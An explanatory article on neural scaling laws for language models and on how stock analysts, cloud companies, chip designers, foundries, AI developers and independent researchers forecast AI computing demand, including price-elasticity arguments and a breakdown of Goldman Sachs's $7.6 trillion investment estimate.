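# Investor and supplier forecasts of AI computing demand, and how they relate to scaling laws

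## What are scaling laws, and who forecasts computing demand?

In AI research, a scaling law is a fitted formula that describes how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase computing, model size and training data. A forecast of computing demand estimates how many chips, data centres or dollars the AI industry will need over the coming years. Chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers, stock analysts and independent researchers all publish such forecasts, each in their own units. The two subjects are easy to confuse because both are called "scaling".

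### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a small piece of text such as a word or part of one. Researchers score its predictions with a number, the loss, which rises when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in compute, the amount of calculation that went into training:

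L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The formula applies when the developer picks the best model size for the compute budget and has enough data. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls steadily, but each reduction takes much more compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2²⁰). The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that the loss can fall to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten at some point, though they saw no sign of it in their data.

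The same paper supplied the usual way of counting training compute. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six model sizes, the shortcut was never off by more than about 10%.

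Their main result was a revised law. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, and the loss cannot fall below it. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which a larger model or more data can lower. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99, of which 0.05 comes from limited model size and 0.25 from limited data, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla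 scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The two papers differ on how to use additional compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both equally, to a little over three times their original size. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. If a developer follows the 2022 advice, the reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it and the rest of the model's loss, the irreducible part, stays the same.

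The 2022 result became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which developers routinely exceed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model will train a smaller one on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a smaller model costs less to run.

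The formulas also describe experimental results and have little theory behind them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model. Their theory predicts them from the statistics of the text, but only when data is the limiting factor, and they tested it on two fairly small datasets. A smooth fall in loss also doesn't guarantee smooth improvement on any particular task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, performance on some tasks improves steadily, while on others it levels off or gets worse.

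### Three meanings of "scaling"

There are no dates in a scaling law. It gives the loss for a quantity of compute, whenever somebody chooses to spend it.

The historical trend in training compute shows how much compute developers have chosen to use. The standard figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly from higher spending. Developers used more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones, and the cost of a training run rose about 3.5 times a year. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, and training xAI's later model Grok 4 took about 5 ×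 10²⁶. The most recent part of the trend is less certain because companies with closed models have disclosed little since early 2025.

The growth in compute budgets could stop tomorrow without contradicting any scaling law, because those laws predict the loss for a given budget, not whether budgets will grow.

The term "scaling" also covers compute that developers use after the initial training on text. Some of it goes into post-training, where a model works through problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Some goes into running the finished model (inference), which can involve generating a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not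 reason in this way. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because much else about the models changed over the same period. The 2020 and 2022 formulas do not describe compute used after the initial training, because their N and D cover only that training and their L measures only next-token prediction.

### Operations, chips, gigawatts and dollars

Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. They commonly measure hardware capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to this unit by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

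These are theoretical speeds. Actual performance also depends on memory, networking and software, and for inference the difference between the two can be large. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

Data-centre builders tend to measure capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, but the computing power each gigawatt supports changes as chips improve. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's own chips, has about 0.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, or 0.64 million per gigawatt. The site cost about $35 billion, or some $50,000 per H100-equivalent,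 including buildings and power equipment.

Forecasts in dollars also have to be converted into compute. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, has risen 49% a year since 2023. If spending grows 70% a year, the compute bought each year grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.5. A forecast in dollars and a forecast in chips can therefore show very different growth rates and still be consistent.

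### The forecasters

Stock analysts at banks and brokers forecast capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. The average of their forecasts for a company is the consensus estimate. For AI, most attention goes to the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centres. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their capex is an imprecise measure of AI demand because it also covers other things. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast* that AI servers took 55% of Microsoft's capex in 2024 but only 33% of Amazon's.

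Cloud companies issue guidance, a public statement of what they plan to spend, usually over the current year. Unlike analysts, they control the outcome they are forecasting. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that hyperscaler capex was growing about 70% a year, and guidance for 2026 implied a similar rate.

Chip designers forecast their own revenue and sometimes their addressable market, which is the total yearly sales open to them and their competitors. The two are easy to confuse. Stocktwits' *How Vera Rubin Chips Will Change AI Computing* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had raised a forecast from $500 billion to $1 trillion through 2027. The article described the figure both as Nvidia's revenue outlook and as demand for AI compute. If the figure is revenue, it excludes sales by Nvidia's rivals.

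Further up the supply chain, foundries manufacture chips that other companies design, and memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory inside AI chip packages. Both plan in terms of wafers (the silicon discs chips are made from) and yearly growth rates. As of April 2025, Dean reported that the foundry TSMC expected AI demand to grow 50% a year and that the memory maker SK Hynix expected 60%.

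AI developers mostly rent their computing, and they state their plans in gigawatts. OpenAI internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The chips behind such a figure will usually also appear in some cloud company's capital spending, so adding the two counts them twice. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate tallies of the compute that exists, who owns it and who uses it. It launched the last of these with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

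Independent researchers try to express all AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Besides Epoch AI's work, the most detailed public example is Dean's forecast, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean's forecast projected a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

| Forecaster | Unit | Usual horizon | Financial interest |
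|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Dollars of capex | One to three years | Employers earn fees from investors and often from the companies covered |
| Cloud companies | Dollars of their own capex | Current year, sometimes the next | Must justify the spending to shareholders |
| Chip designers | Revenue or addressable market, in dollars | Two to five years | Sell the chips; high figures support the share price |
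| Foundries and memory makers | Wafers, yearly growth rates | Two to five years | Gain from demand, but pay for idle factories if it falls short |
| AI developers | Gigawatts | Two years or more | Need investors and suppliers to commit early |
| Independent researchers | H100-equivalents | Two to five years | Sell no hardware; some take paid commissions |

### Installed stock and yearly additions

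Some of these forecasts count all the AI chips in existence (the installed stock), while others count only the chips added in a year. The two grow at such different rates that confusing them can mislead readers.

Epoch AI's sales records add up to about 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, of which 5.3 million were added that year. In 2025 additions grew 2.7 times, to about 14 million, which brought the stock to roughly 21 million (Epoch AI rounds it to 20 million), three times its level a year before. If chip makers had sold the same amount again in 2026, the stock would have grown by two thirds, to 35 million, even though sales had not grown at all. To triple the stock again, they would have had to sell 42 million.

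Revenue, capex and wafer forecasts track additions to computing capacity, but what AI developers can train and run depends on the total installed. Even careful sources confuse the two. Epoch AI once described "total available computing capacity" as growing 3.3-fold a year, although it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales. In a snapshot from late 2026, it estimated that sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

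The stock figures are approximate. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most chips span a factor of about two. Its totals also don't subtract retired hardware, but this matters little while each year's additions are much larger than those of a few years earlier. The delay between sale and operation matters more. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if that delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

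## Does a scaling law say how much computing will be bought?

A scaling law gives the compute needed for a certain improvement in loss, but not how much compute will be bought. Whether anyone pays for the improvement depends on what better models are useful for, what customers will spend on them and what chips cost, none of which are in the formula.

The improvements are expensive. Suppose a developer wants to cut the loss by 10%. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, compute has to grow by a factor of

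(1 / 0.9)^(1 / 0.05) = (1 / 0.9)^20 ≈ 8.2

Cutting the loss by a further 10% multiplies the compute by 8.2 again, to about 68 times the original. That formula has no minimum loss, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. With the 2022 formula, cutting the reducible loss by 10% takes only about twice the compute. But the reducible part is small. For Chinchilla, it was about 0.25 out of a total loss of 1.94, so cutting it by 10% would lower the total by only about 1.3%.

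Both calculations assume that training methods stay the same, but in practice they improve. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) use an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. Steady growth in compute would not produce this acceleration under either formula.

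### From loss to a chip order

Predicting chip orders from a lower loss requires four estimates: how much useful ability the lower loss adds, how much people are willing to pay for that ability, how much spending results, and how many chips that spending buys.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is closely linked to ability and is the key to understanding AI progress, and published OpenAI's measurements. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An 8% cut in loss separated GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, which makes the large amount of computing needed for a 10% cut easier to justify. But nobody could have predicted from a scaling law that the mathematical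 results would begin at about 0.76.

A model's loss also doesn't determine what it can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as for the best downloadable models overall (the 95% interval is 35% to 75%). Better post-training is the likely reason.

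How much customers will pay for a more capable model depends heavily on the task. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. On an index of benchmark scores, the models used for programming averaged 0.51 and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers paid $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for work on search-engine rankings. For most work on OpenRouter, the best available model was not worth its price to customers. It scored above 0.7, but about nine tenths of all tokens went through models scoring 0.6 or less.

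Even where customers would pay a lot, sellers may not collect it. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Most of the benefit of that ability therefore now goes to customers. Developers can also spend more than they earn for as long as investors fund them. In mid-2026 the technology analyst Evans wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* that training new models cost far more than existing ones earned. Investors cover the difference because they expect revenue later, so how much developers can spend depends on that expectation as well as on current sales.

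### Spending and price-performance

The conversion from spending to chips is simple arithmetic:

growth in compute bought = growth in hardware spending × growth in price-performance

If spending rises 70% in a year and a dollar buys 30% more computing speed, the total computing speed bought rises 121%, because the two growth factors multiply (1.7 × 1.3 = 2.21).

The equation is a good check on forecasts, though it predicts nothing itself because it is true by definition. A forecast that compute purchases will grow 2.2 times a year while spending grows 1.3 times a year implies that price-performance will rise 1.7 times a year. Small differences in the growth of price-performance matter over several years. Hao and Merrill use a yearly gain of 1.37 times, while Epoch AI uses 1.49. If spending grows 1.7 times a year, yearly compute purchases after five years will be 53 times their starting level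 with a yearly price-performance gain of 1.3 times, and about 104 times with a gain of 1.49.

A scaling law can predict how the loss will change as computing budgets change, but the budgets have to come from a forecast of demand. Suppose the largest training run uses a fixed share of the computing bought each year. If purchases grow 2.2-fold a year, the 8.2-fold increase in computing needed to cut the loss by 10% takes a little over two and a half years. If spending stays flat and only price-performance improves, by 30% a year, it takes eight years.

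### Cheaper work and total compute

When AI developers learn to do the same work with less compute, total demand for compute could rise or fall. The argument that it will rise, which is the optimistic one for chip makers, relies on the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal, because coal power had become worth using for more things. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI: "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." Investors heard this argument often after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

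More work does not have to mean more compute. Total compute rises only if use grows by a larger factor than compute per task falls. Suppose better software cuts the compute for a task, and its price, to a third, and customers then run ten times as many tasks. Total compute rises 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 times. Economists measure such a response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls 1%. For large changes it is the ratio of the logarithms, here log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1. In general, if the cost per task falls by a factor F and the elasticity is ε,

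change in total compute = F^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1, a threefold fall in cost triples use, so total compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises to only 1.7 times its earlier level, and compute falls by 42%.

This applies when each task takes less compute. If tasks get cheaper because chips get cheaper, each task still needs as many operations as before, so any growth in use raises the total number of operations. *Spending* on chips, however, rises only if the elasticity is above 1. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore hold even if demand responds too weakly to price for a forecast in dollars to hold. In both cases the seller also has to pass the saving on, since customers respond only to the price they pay.

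Computing has been through a long period in which efficiency roughly kept pace with use. From 2010 to 2018, the amount of computation in the world's data centres grew 550%, while their electricity use grew only about 6%, according to figures in Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. They attribute this partly to limits on demand, because markets matured and people have limited attention for video and social media. They expect reasoning models to be different, because more compute keeps producing better answers and so any saving can be used for longer reasoning. That claim is about what the models can do with compute, and customers can stop being willing to pay for better answers long before the answers stop improving.

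Several things could hold the elasticity below 1. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work inside organisations, lists the main ones: there may be little unmet demand, the additional work may have little value, the law may limit automation, or people may not trust the results. Checking and integrating the output may also cost much more than running the model.

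That last point can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose compute makes up 20% of the cost of a finished task and human review makes up the other 80%. If the cost of compute falls to a third, the full cost falls by only 13%. Even if customers respond to the full cost with an elasticity of 2.1, use grows about 35% and total compute falls by more than half. The elasticity with respect to the price of compute alone is only about 0.27. This elasticity may rise as models become more reliable and review is automated.

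### Estimates of the elasticity

The published estimates mostly cover short periods or parts of the market, and the higher ones include a lot of switching between sellers. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offer the same downloadable model at different prices. From about 32,500 daily observations, they estimated an elasticity of 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could easily be below 1. Much of the response comes from customers moving to a cheaper provider of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller and that a short-run rebound in total compute is unlikely. They drew no conclusion about the long run, because firms may take years to decide how to use AI.

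Anthropic compared the tasks in a million requests that business customers sent to its models in August 2025. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more were 0.29% less common. On that estimate, a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. Anthropic called the analysis preliminary, and cost explained very little of the variation between tasks. The comparison cannot show what happens when every task becomes cheaper at once and companies have time to build new products around the lower price.

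*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise found demand inelastic overall. But it found some evidence of a rebound in the use of cheap, fast models, which developers built into many more products as prices fell.

A promotion in the summer of 2026 shows that figures for single models can mislead. For most of its 19 days, OpenAI's Terra model cost about 60% less on OpenRouter and its Luna model about 90% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Taken at face value, these figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But the two models' combined share of the marketplace also rose about elevenfold, from 0.7% to 7.8%, and roughly three quarters of that gain came from other developers. Because their share grew almost as fast as their use, total traffic can have grown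 by no more than about a third, and most of the apparent new demand was existing demand that had moved from other models.

Data on company budgets are just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on what American businesses pay for tokens. The effective price had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. In August the top 1% of spenders, who account for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. Falling prices and falling spending suggest an elasticity below 1, but part of the price fall came from businesses choosing cheaper models. Only three months earlier, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) had reported an economist's warning that lower prices were pushing companies' AI spending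 up.

None of these elasticity estimates can explain the growth in AI use over several years, and price may not be its main cause. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly constant, even though the price of any given level of ability fell sharply, because customers kept moving to better models. Use grew enormously over the same period. Better models and wider adoption seem to have raised demand at a given price, which an elasticity does not measure.

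### Do scaling laws drive demand anyway?

Scaling laws could still drive compute purchases indirectly if better models create demand. The best argument for this starts with developers having to risk money on a large training run before they have a product to sell. They can fit a scaling law to small runs and use it to estimate the large run's loss in advance, as DeepMind did before training Chinchilla. Few other research projects offer investors such a reliable estimate of the technical result.

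Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, extended the argument to revenue in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He concluded that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop soon. This follows if both premises are true. Suppose I = log C, where I is intelligence and C is resources. If value grew only in proportion to I, each tenfold increase in resources would add the same fixed amount of value, and larger runs would soon stop being profitable. If value grows exponentially with I, it is proportional to C^k for some constant k, and it keeps up with cost only if k is at least 1. If value grows faster than exponentially with I, it eventually exceeds the cost whatever the constants. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely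 on the premise about value, for which scaling laws give no evidence. Hao and Merrill also point out that Altman has an obvious interest in the claim and that its terms are not well defined.

Competition could make developers spend even when the industry as a whole gains little. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. A developer that stops improving its models can expect to lose customers quickly, and since scaling laws are public, each developer has a good idea of what its rivals could achieve with more compute. This is a plausible reason to match a rival's training runs, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect and doesn't show how large the runs have to be. In the same data, most major releases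 caused no unusual jump in total token use, so much of this spending may go toward competing for the same customers.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with the idea that compute brings in revenue. According to Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. This is credible because demand exceeded supply during this period, as Evans also observes. But revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together even if it was mostly revenue growth that led to more compute. A company that needs chips to serve waiting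 customers would also need them regardless of the exponent in a scaling law.

Hao and Merrill's economic model shows how much spending on computing depends on what customers will pay for quality. A single developer without competitors chooses the size of its AI model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. A simplified scaling law links size and data to the AI model's quality, and customers pay more per token for higher quality. Hao and Merrill keep the scaling law fixed and vary how quickly the price rises with quality. If the price rises with the logarithm of quality, their default, the most profitable training budget grows by a factor of at most 4.1 a year. If it rises in direct proportion to quality, the limit is above seven.

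They compare these limits with the actual growth in training compute, about fivefold a year, and conclude that on the default assumption developers are spending too much. But the 4.1 limit applies to growth in dollars spent, while the fivefold figure measures growth in operations. At the 37% yearly gain in price-performance that they assume, 4.1 times the dollars buys about 5.6 times the operations, so actual growth is within the limit. That doesn't prove the spending is profitable, because the most profitable rate could be well below the limit. When training data is scarce, the best training budget in the model instead falls as hardware improves, because the developer has no additional data to train on with the cheaper compute.

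The argument against scaling laws as a driver of demand is that a lower loss does not necessarily bring in more revenue. A developer can reach its predicted loss and still find that rivals have reached it too, that a cheaper model is good enough for most customers, or that the companies building products on top of the model keep most of the profit. Evans thinks current trends point this way. OpenAI also gives more weight to customers than to the loss when it describes how it makes investment decisions. It lists growth in users and workloads, business commitments, use of its paid interfaces, utilisation and revenue, alongside progress in capability and efficiency.

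The evidence for this sceptical view is stronger on profits than on the quantity of compute. Evans prefers to compare AI with mobile data, where traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years while other companies captured the value. Mobile operators still invest about $200 billion a year on revenue of about $1 trillion. If AI developers end up in the same position, they could keep buying a great deal of compute, but only as much as their revenue from customers allowed.

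## How are the forecasts made, and what part do scaling laws play in them?

None of the main forecasts uses a scaling law in its calculation. Forecasters start from customers' orders or finances, estimates of chip sales, or past growth, and project spending or capacity without estimating how much better the resulting models will be. Nvidia and the consultancy Deloitte cite scaling laws to explain why demand should keep growing, but their arguments have little connection to the numbers they forecast.

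### Orders and supply

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast its revenue a full year ahead for the first time. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that she expected revenue to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028. Customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double, but Nvidia had secured only enough supply for about 70% growth.

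The forecast is therefore the smaller of what customers want and what Nvidia's suppliers can deliver. Since supply set the figure, it mainly reflects how fast the makers of memory, wafers and other components can expand. Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. When an analyst asked which shortages were worst, Huang declined to rank them and said the entire supply chain was stretched.

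Stock analysts had expected much less. The consensus before the call was growth of 44%, according to S&P Global (2026), or revenue of about $570 billion. The research firm Morningstar had also forecast about $570 billion. Gerut (2026) calculated in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that 70% growth implied $690 billion to $700 billion. After the call, Morningstar predicted in *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* that even Nvidia's figure would prove too low. Analysts know less than Nvidia about its orders and supply contracts, so much of their forecasting consists of adjusting to what the company tells them.

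*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Kress raised the forecast to 75% in November. This raised expected revenue by more than the extra five percentage points alone would have, because the base revenue had also risen, as Kress pointed out in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Nvidia's third-quarter revenue was $115.8 billion, compared with its guidance of $108 billion. Adding only that difference to the base puts fiscal 2028 revenue at roughly $730 billion.

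Revenue growth also differs from growth in compute, partly because prices rise. Gerut quotes an investor who estimated that Nvidia had recently raised prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory. If prices rose 15% and revenue 70%, Nvidia would be selling only 48% more hardware, measured at constant prices. Nvidia also earns more per gigawatt of data centre from newer systems, with about $25 billion from Blackwell and about $40 billion from its successor, Vera Rubin. If all sales moved from Blackwell to Vera Rubin in a single year, revenue would rise 60% with no increase in gigawatts, although each gigawatt would do far more computing.

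Scaling laws could still influence the order book indirectly, through the chips that AI developers order for planned training runs. Kress estimated that the major AI developers would account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). The developers' total demand is larger, because they also rent capacity from cloud companies, which order chips themselves. But customers' forecasts are private, so outsiders can't check how much of the demand comes from planned training runs. Customers also have a reason to ask for more than they need during a shortage.

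### Sizing the market from the top down

Chip designers also forecast the whole market some years ahead. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, Huang predicted that yearly spending on data centres would reach $1 trillion by 2028, two years earlier than he had expected. Kindig (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Predicts AI Spending Will Increase 300%+ in 3 Years*, lists his two reasons: the world was moving from general-purpose processors to accelerated chips, and large companies had realised that future software would need capital investment. Both are plausible reasons for growth, but neither gives a growth rate from which the $1 trillion figure could be derived.

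AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this kind of chip, makes similar estimates. Deloitte took its figure of more than $400 billion for AI chips in 2028 from a press interview with AMD's chief executive. AMD bases forecasts of its own sales more specifically on new products. In November 2026 Kindig's firm reported that AMD expected its revenue from AI chips to more than double in 2027, as it began selling its Helios system in volume. A product launch is a reasonable basis for forecasting one company's sales, but not necessarily total demand, because the buyers may have switched from a competitor.

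Another top-down method multiplies gigawatts by revenue per gigawatt, and the result depends heavily on the revenue figure. Huang said in March 2025 that each gigawatt was worth $40 billion to $50 billion to Nvidia. Kindig, who owns Nvidia shares, applied this to the 9.5 gigawatts of data centres whose construction had begun since the start of 2023, and got $380 billion to $475 billion. But Nvidia later said a gigawatt brought in about $18 billion with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and $25 billion with Blackwell. At those rates, the same 9.5 gigawatts would be worth about $170 billion to $240 billion, even if Nvidia's AI systems filled all of the space.

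### Checking with the customers' customers

TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and AMD, has more reason to be careful because it pays for the factories before the revenue arrives. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether AI demand might be a bubble. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." The company was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in one year, and Wei said doing so carelessly would be a disaster.

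TSMC's customers are the chip designers, who sell to the cloud companies. Wei had spent three or four months talking to both, including all of the large cloud providers. He asked the cloud providers what they used AI for, and they showed him evidence that it was helping their businesses grow. One told him that AI had increased the use of its social media service. Wei compared what they told him with TSMC's own experience, where AI had raised factory productivity by 1% or 2%. He also checked the providers' finances and concluded that they were "very rich", richer than TSMC.

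He then asked whether other shortages would leave the chips idle. The cloud providers answered that they had been working on their electricity supply for five or six years and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC separately checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and Wei was satisfied with those too.

TSMC combines these enquiries with a top-down view of the market, and discusses capacity with customers at least two to three years in advance. Using this process, it forecast in January 2026 that its revenue from AI chips would grow at an annual rate in the mid-to-high fifties percent from 2024 to 2029. When asked whether the semiconductor industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said he did not know, though he thought AI demand looked endless.

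Of the suppliers' methods, this is the most direct test of demand, because it covers both the use of the chips and the ability to pay for them. But Wei's informants wanted TSMC to build more, so they had a reason to give him encouraging answers. The cloud companies' wealth is also weak evidence that the AI developers renting from them can pay. According to Nvidia, those developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, and some need Nvidia's help to get credit. The cloud industry's backlog of orders reached $2.5 trillion in November 2026, but its reliability depends on the companies that placed the orders.

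Wei's account does not use scaling laws. He asked whether AI was earning money for the companies using it, which affects demand more directly than the next model's loss does.

### Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion

In *Tracking Trillions*, published by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) calculate that the world will invest about $7.6 trillion in AI computing from 2026 to 2031. Of this, $5.1 trillion goes to chips and the systems around them, $2.1 trillion to data centres and $0.4 trillion to power. Yearly investment rises from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion.

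The calculation starts from what Goldman's stock analysts expected, as of 3 March 2026, Nvidia to sell to data centres. Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on compute, and work out the total from its revenue. They convert that total into chips at $80,500 each, including the rest of the server, and then into electrical power at 3,000 watts per chip. They assume that new data centres cost $15 million per megawatt and new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. They also assume that existing buildings house 15% of the chips in 2026 and 30% in 2031, which reduces the need for construction.

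In the model, 2026 spending on compute is $494 billion, which buys about 6.1 million chips. These chips draw about 18.4 gigawatts, and 15.6 gigawatts of that needs new buildings. At $15 million per megawatt, the buildings cost about $235 billion, close to the published $232 billion. Lee and Greenbaum also list a 20% overhead for cooling and other equipment, but their figures match this calculation only without that overhead.

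They also list growth of 5% a year "past the projection period (2031)". Spending on compute grows 15% in 2030 and then exactly 5% in 2031, so the assumption already seems to apply to 2031, which would make the last year of the total a placeholder.

The table gives the effect of raising each assumption by a tenth while holding the others fixed, calculated from the published totals.

| Assumption | Value in the model | Effect on the $7.6 trillion of a 10% higher value |
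|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Analysts' estimates, March 2026 | +$760 billion |
| Nvidia's share of compute spending | 75% | −$690 billion |
| Power per chip | 3,000 watts | +$250 billion |
| Price per chip | $80,500 | −$230 billion |
| Cost of data centres | $15 million per megawatt | +$215 billion |
| Cost of power supply | $2,500 per kilowatt | +$36 billion |
| Growth in 2031 | 5% | +$8 billion |

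Nvidia's revenue affects the total most, because everything else scales with it. A higher chip price lowers the total. The model fixes spending on compute first, so at a higher price the same money buys fewer chips, which need less space and power.

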